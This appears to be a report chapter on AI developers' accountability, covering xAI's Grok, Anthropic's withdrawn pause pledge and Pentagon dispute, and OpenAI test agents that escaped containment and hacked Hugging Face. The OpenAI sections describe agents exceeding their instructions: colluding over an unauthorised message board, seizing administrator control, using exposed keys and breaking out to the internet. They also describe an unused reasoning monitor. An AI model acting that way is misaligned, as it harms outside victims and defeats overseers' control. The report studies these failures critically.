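Grok's history suggests that clear attribution is not enough to make a leader careful. Musk runs xAI, advertises Grok to his followers and answers its critics himself, and he shared one of the pictures that set off the craze. Yet less than six months after the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI had a much larger failure under his leadership.

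Part of the explanation may be that a leader who is identified with a product gets credit as well as blame. In 2025 xAI was trying to win users from bigger rivals, partly by offering a chatbot with fewer limits. Musk could expect some of his audience to like him more for it. He dismissed the British government's threats as "any excuse for censorship", which turned an accusation about his product into an argument about free speech.

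Ownership is the other part of the explanation. The public also identified Kyle Vogt with Cruise, but General Motors, its majority owner, could replace him. Elon Musk both ran and controlled xAI, so no separate owner could dismiss him. The comparison suggests that attributing a company's decisions to its leader matters mainly when someone else can act on it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers only two companies and Cruise also needed a permit to operate.

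Musk's defenders could rightly say that he has more to lose than a hired chief executive, because any fine or lost market reduces the value of his own shares. But Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that he can sell as much of his stake as he likes without weakening his control, so he could reduce his financial exposure and keep the same power. The sums involved have also been small for a company of this size. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, only partly because of complaints about Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. It lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, Fortune reported.

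A large enough penalty might still restrain an owner whom nobody can dismiss. Minnesota has passed a law that allows penalties of up to $500,000 per unlawful use against companies whose AI tools create such images. At the maximum penalty, 1,060 uses would exhaust SpaceX's litigation reserve. xAI sued to block the law in July 2026.

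## Anthropic, 2026: a pause pledge withdrawn and military terms refused

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Two days later it refused terms that would have let the US Defense Department use Claude for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Neither decision put a harmful product on the market, so there were no victims like the injured pedestrian in the Cruise case or the bereaved family in the GPT-4o case. Anthropic got bad press for withdrawing the promise, and it was blacklisted within a week of refusing the military's terms.

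### The old policy and the new one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) described the original as a set of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to comply. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

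Version 3 distinguishes between safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company now sets itself goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances outside experts will see the report with few or no redactions and review it publicly.

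Anthropic could still pause, but according to Mentat's anonymous critique *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the company's leaders would first have to decide that two conditions held at once. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Outsiders will probably learn more about Anthropic's models under the new policy than under the old one. But they can no longer ask the fairly simple question of whether the required safeguards are in place and, if not, whether training has stopped.

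### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Claude now passes most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have come out. Second, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

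The company was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Mentat quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

The point about the strongest safeguards is a good one, since a promise to stop until an impossible condition is met would stop the company permanently. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous would ordinarily have grounds for more caution. Anthropic says it did apply the safeguards in such cases. It also says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse.

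*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The essay concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company is responsible for that impression. A critic replying to the essay on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold it to account on that basis.

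Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI lab's safety promises worthless.

### Who could have enforced the pledge

Probably nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the pause pledge. The company has always described the policy as voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but Anthropic says it meets those requirements through separate documents. A state attorney general might have argued that the pledge misled customers, much as Florida argues about OpenAI's safety claims, but that case would be hard to win because Anthropic announced and explained the change itself.

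Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its shareholders could in theory have sued over how its directors balanced competing interests. Suing has been easier since the company listed on Nasdaq in November, because holding $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, is now enough. But Anthropic's published reasons would do much to satisfy the law's lenient test.

That left the board, and the unusual body that elects most of it.

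### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to stop investors' interests from overriding its public purpose. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements for the five trustees are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust, and recent appointees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the arrival of another trustee in October.

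The Trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board on 7 October, the Trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor representative. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so at that point the Trust's three directors could not outvote Amodei even if they all agreed.

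Investors have been able to change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* collected public statements that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such provision in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which the company has not published.

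The listing gave the founders more power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, which lets them elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, founder control ends only some time after fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share.

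The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but four directors it had chosen could. Nobody at SpaceX can dismiss Elon Musk. Anthropic's directors might still have to back down, as OpenAI's board did. That board had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman but gave way when the staff sided with him. If Anthropic's founders and employees could vote to change the Trust, they would not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did.

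Anthropic says the Trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The Trust's best-documented acts are appointments. Anthropic's announcement of version 3 doesn't mention the Trust, and the Trust is not publicly known to have blocked or endorsed either the new policy or the refusal of the military's terms. The trustees also advise the board and management, so they may have had a say in private, but the public has no way of asking what it was.

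### The refusal and the blacklisting

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new policy, and gave him until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

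On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude on defence work either. CGTN (2026) reported that no American company had publicly received the supply chain risk label before.

The government had a serious argument about accountability. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance or weapons, but they have no vote on Anthropic's terms of service. Still, a supplier doesn't control the military by declining to sell for some purposes. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that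 Anthropic's lawyer made roughly this point in May, saying the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. The blacklisting went well beyond that, because it also restricted what other companies could buy.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. It sued in California on 9 March. In that case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, along with directives against the company that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic again and made the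 order permanent.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might interfere with a system (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The Washington majority therefore thought the government did not need to show bad intent. It accepted that Claude might fail the military during an operation, based on evidence that the model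 had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The department had not given Anthropic the notice the law required, but the majority treated this as a harmless error. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute to require malicious intent.

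The win in California has been of limited use to Anthropic's defence business because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, "the government only had to win once". In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

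Much of the technology industry took Anthropic's side, at least in the legal argument. Trade associations and people working in AI filed briefs in the California case, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, criticised the Washington ruling for the uncertainty it created. Contractors had an obvious interest in the ruling, since they could be designated next. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump quoted Anthropic's own warnings about AI in support of the Pentagon. Executives who read that may well conclude that it is safer to say less about the dangers of their own products.

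### What each decision cost

Anthropic appears to have faced far worse consequences for holding to a limit than for dropping one. Its refusal of the military terms lost it defence business and led to more than eight months of litigation. Its withdrawal of the pause pledge led to no known fines, lawsuits or job losses. A chief executive who compared the two could conclude that it is riskier to be visibly cautious than to break a promise.

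Anthropic's finances make its caution look less costly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent above the second quarter's, and $33.24 billion over nine months. Those figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when the dispute broke out, so quarterly revenue more than tripled while the government was trying to remove Claude from its supply chain. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. They had their own reasons to invest, since several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, and Alphabet and Microsoft also compete with it, but the blacklisting evidently did not deter them.

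The refusal may even have helped sales, since some customers will prefer a supplier that has stood up to the Pentagon over surveillance. The revenue figures can't show whether it did, because sales might have grown as fast or faster without the dispute. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter to disappointing models and a strong rival from OpenAI.

Amodei does not seem to have faced personal consequences for either decision. He is still chief executive, and he and the other founders have had more formal control since the listing than before it. The government's sanctions applied to the company.

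The Pentagon is also unlike most of the people whom caution annoys. A company that delays a product, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model in September, loses sales but does not normally provoke a cabinet secretary. The two courts disagree about why Anthropic was sanctioned. If Judge Lin is right, the government was punishing public criticism, and a company that refused the same terms quietly might have been treated less harshly. The D.C. Circuit thought the order was unrelated to Anthropic's advocacy and followed from its refusal of the contract term, which would mean Anthropic was sanctioned for the limit itself.

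The better explanation for the difference in consequences is who was aggrieved. Hegseth wanted something from Anthropic and had legal powers to use when he didn't get it. If dropping the pledge makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, the general public bears that risk but has no contract with Anthropic and no injury to sue over yet. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and actually paused, its customers and investors would have had a grievance, and they can act on it quickly. So the asymmetry is probably real, but it depends on who has power over the company and would disappear if the public had an equally strong representative.

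### Whether to keep a pledge that no longer seems useful

Any sanction for withdrawing the pledge might seem wrong. If Anthropic had come to believe that pausing alone would make the world less safe, keeping the promise would have meant doing harm for the sake of consistency. A worse option was to keep the pledge but define the higher safety levels so loosely that the company could always comply. Anthropic says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Companies that announce a retreat should be better off than companies that conceal one, and a heavy penalty for candour would leave them worse off.

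But the pledge was meant for exactly this situation. Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and a promise to stop despite pressure is worth little if pressure is a good enough reason to withdraw it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has honestly changed its mind or just found its promise inconvenient. An independent body could help if the company needed its consent before weakening a safety commitment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be an obvious candidate, though it would be a stronger check if the founders and employees could not overrule it.

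On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds much like the pledge he had withdrawn nine months earlier, but Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to investors to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. It is hard to say what Anthropic would have to do to break the new promise, whereas the 2023 version tied a pause to particular capabilities and safeguards.

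## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: the missed warnings and the company's response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the AI development hub. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. The breach came from internal deployment, unlike the failures of Cruise's cars, GPT-4o and Grok, which were all in public use at the time. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Outsiders therefore could not see or question the company's decisions beforehand, and most of what they know about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

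### Testing with some safeguards off

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI uses such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, and it turns off some safeguards because a refusal shows little about how well the model can hack. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it needs these measurements to design protections for the models it releases. This is a good reason, but with those safeguards off, the company relies on the barriers around the model and on somebody noticing if they fail.

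OpenAI already had a system that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used the system on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It did not use the system on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The version available at the time may have done worse, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Leaving the monitor off was a separate choice from turning the safeguards off, and it is hard to see why measuring a model's skill required leaving it off. OpenAI's account does not name anyone who made either choice.

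### The warnings from May to July

In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents that were supposed to be working separately. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using a company software service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

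A week later the agents' activity caused an outage in the service. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, fixed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But one team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had seen it eight days before the incident. OpenAI's chronology records that the tests resumed, but not who approved the restart or whether Altman, another executive or the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard any of the warnings.

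Engineers often leave names out of incident reviews so that colleagues will admit mistakes, and it would be unfair to make a junior employee on a night shift answer for the whole company. But OpenAI could have said which senior post had the authority to stop the tests. In its plan of action, the company promises to clarify who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July.

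The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than the decision to restart the tests in July. The agents were supposed to be hacking something, so suspicious activity could have looked like part of the test. By 5 July, however, they had taken over part of OpenAI's real infrastructure. Staff responded and reported the weakness to the software's maker, but they restarted the tests within two days. They had fixed one fault without dealing with the agents' readiness to look for another. Financial Express reported that OpenAI later admitted it had first seen the July incident primarily as a security issue.

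### How OpenAI learned of the breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI began a separate investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

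A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI learned what its agents had done, and it needed the victim's help to be sure. It disclosed its part within about a day of finding out. Cruise's executives lost their jobs largely because they had not corrected an incomplete account, so OpenAI's quick disclosure may have protected its leaders.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible, but the agents kept trying, encouraged one another to go beyond their instructions, and exploited previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed. Its technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should have", which is closer to an admission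 of fault.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the only outside investigation whose findings are public. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task.

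METR's investigators had unusually good access to the agents' records, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned reforms. It could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Because there was so much material, METR relied heavily on AI to analyse it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

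METR's findings are much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of what managers should have expected. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the report does not establish when the researchers noticed. One of the investigators, in a personal post republished from the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "an absolutely wild incident". If specialists were startled by the scale of the attack, it would be harsh to blame OpenAI's managers for failing to predict that 700 agents would cooperate, though they could still have expected a smaller escape.

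METR wants independent investigators to examine root causes too, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI has done some of this work itself, though it is judging its own remedies. It found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

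Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate OpenAI, and he shared it with some board members after a hacker got into the company's internal messages.

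These warnings were mostly about outsiders getting into OpenAI's systems, not about its own agents getting out, as happened in July. In a complaint closer to the July incident, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its test environments, and that employees often modified these tools without always checking the changes for new weaknesses. They described this as a risk from outside attackers, and it is unclear whether the board heard the complaint. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

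The strongest evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen a breach is the list of earlier incidents it published in September. According to the list, OpenAI discovered three of them on 25 May: agents had exchanged messages through the company's software service, a model had used somebody's exposed access key without permission, and another model had uploaded a file to the internet without telling the user. OpenAI had known since April that agents were sharing files through public websites.

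The attack on Hugging Face combined much the same behaviours on a far larger scale. OpenAI's managers could have predicted that agents with a record of this behaviour might reach somebody else's computers, especially after 5 July, though probably not the target or the number of agents. The years of general complaints about weak security are weaker evidence that managers were warned, because an executive may not learn from such complaints which test to stop.

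### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scores on their attempts, for its latest models intended for release. Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, two days after it published its report.

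OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, made the reassignment, which is one of the few decisions in the affair attributed to a named person. The company says its response to the breach came at "significant cost" and delayed its research, but it hasn't published a figure.

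Under another new rule, staff responding to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. When on-call staff faced this kind of decision on 27 June, somebody had to justify stopping the test, but now somebody has to justify continuing. This should help cautious employees, who can pause an expensive run without having to persuade a manager that it is dangerous. The rule will be harder to keep if false alarms become common and the pauses start to delay important work.

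In August, OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which had worked on catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development, CTech reported. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records concerns that the change would dilute oversight. Specialists may hear about problems sooner if they work beside the people training the models. But if each group looks after its own risk, it may be hard to say who should have noticed a danger that involved several of them, as this incident did.

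In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of model misbehaviour. The company promised to report incidents sooner, even before it had fully fixed the behaviour, and to explain how it discovered each one, whether it did any harm and what questions remained. This would have been useful in June, when an outside researcher might have seen more in the message board than the on-call staff did. But Financial Express's list of what the reports will cover does not include who received a warning or who decided how to respond. OpenAI also still decides which incidents to report.

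Critics doubt that OpenAI will disclose incidents promptly. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three advocates, points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after the victim had announced it. That is true but slightly unfair, since OpenAI says it did not know about its part until 20 July. The article is more persuasive about another incident, which OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

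### What the board did

OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the breach. The technical report adds that the reforms have gone through OpenAI's usual safety review, which includes the committee and an internal group of safety leaders. Neither document explains what the committee asked for or changed. The OpenAI Foundation has not presented Paul Christiano's September appointment to the committee as a response to the breach.

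The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the breach, because nobody was planning to release the prototype. To intervene, the committee would have had to ask about internal tests or hear from somebody who was worried about them.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to ABC Color's *Sam Altman defiende que IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento* (2026). Altman played this down, telling CNBC that the model had done a little worse on some safety tests and posed no big, frightening danger, as Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν* reported. He described the decision as extra caution and said OpenAI had held models back before.

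If Altman's description is accurate, OpenAI gave up a launch over a fairly small shortfall, which is good evidence that it had become more careful. He had some reason to understate the problem, since people would have asked more questions about a model that frightened its own maker. The published accounts don't show whether the committee blocked the model or management withdrew it first. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up less by shelving a successor than it would have if it had no new model to sell.

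### Altman's explanation, and what the executives lost

OpenAI's leaders said little at first. At a meeting with journalists in July, Brockman avoided questions about the breach because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In September Altman called it an "accident" and "obviously a terrifying incident", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026).

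Altman went further at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, two days after California sued OpenAI over the breach. According to Infobae, he called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's claim that OpenAI had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hidden information from the public. He said he had learned how serious it was from a message by a security team member who had never seen anything like it. In Infobae's account, he did not explain why the earlier warnings had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

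Altman also repeated his argument that OpenAI makes its systems safe by releasing them and learning from real use. Brockman supported him, saying it would be far more frightening to build a system in isolation and switch it on only when it was finished. This is a reasonable defence of releasing ChatGPT early, but it doesn't fit the breach very well, because the prototype was not for release and Hugging Face had not agreed to help test it. A better defence would have been that OpenAI must measure dangerous abilities somewhere, though that would have raised the question of why it did so without its monitor.

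At the same event, Altman said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He explained himself, but an interviewer can only embarrass him, so his appearance was not accountability in Bovens's sense.

Altman and Brockman still had their jobs in November. The main published accounts of the breach do not report that any executive lost a post or pay over it, but companies can cut a bonus or move a manager without announcing it. The OECD's entry mentions leadership exits at OpenAI in August but does not attribute them to the breach.

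According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, Altman's reported salary is about $76,000 a year and he holds no equity in OpenAI, so cutting his pay would have made little difference to him. Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in the year, so he had much more to lose if the breach damaged the company.

The largest commercial consequence may be the delay to OpenAI's share offering. In September Altman said it would be ill-advised to go public then, "given everything happening with safety". OpenAI postponed the offering beyond 2026, while Anthropic went ahead with its own that November. But OpenAI can still sell shares later, and Altman said it was under no pressure to do so sooner.

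### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the breach, and Wang helped run the company's programme for setting out the evidence that a model is safe.

Korbak says he was called to a meeting with the head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking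 too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking the company's intellectual property.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time. They describe the investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was developing its policies while the work was under way. Wang's case was different and involved an executive's email, which she had permission to use for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology publication, for an article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

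OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the statement, in which the company said that its investigation had found more than the letter described, that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

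Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may fire someone for mishandling secrets even if that person has raised inconvenient concerns, and it has good reasons not to publish employees' records. The researchers can give only their own side, and they may not know everything OpenAI found. But OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of rules that changed during the investigation. If the policies were clear, OpenAI could publish them without discussing anyone's conduct, and the remaining staff would then know what they may tell an outside investigator.

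The dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns even if OpenAI had good cause. In May and June, staff noticed what the agents were doing, but the warning did not reach the leaders who needed it. OpenAI's new alarms should help when an agent does something obviously dangerous. They are less useful for slow changes, such as models' reasoning becoming harder to monitor, which a researcher has to notice, interpret and argue about with managers. A researcher who does so now knows that three colleagues who worked on the problem lost their jobs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why".

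Some employees may say less, particularly to outside organisations. There is no direct evidence yet that they have, and such silence would be hard to measure. OpenAI's staff had spoken up before. According to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development. The letter was also a warning to the Safety and Security Committee, though its writers sent it after they had lost their jobs.

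Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. On 16 November OpenAI announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation where Balesni used to work, to evaluate its models independently. The researchers could give the committee information that doesn't depend on managers or nervous employees, provided they can choose what to examine and report to the committee directly. In the summer OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and an evaluator working under the same terms could again miss a warning like the one in May.

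## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: the response of the public, legislators and courts

After the breach of Hugging Face, no American regulator could simply suspend OpenAI's tests, because the company did not need a licence to run them. By contrast, California's DMV had taken away Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after a crash. Officials who wanted to act against OpenAI had to write letters, issue subpoenas or persuade a judge, and California took almost four months to reach a court.

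Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena three weeks later. Its announcement, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names the chief executive in its title, but Alabama used the subpoena to demand answers from the company.

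### California's two claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. He is suing partly under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. He is also suing for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the risk careless testing poses to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs the tests' value to society.

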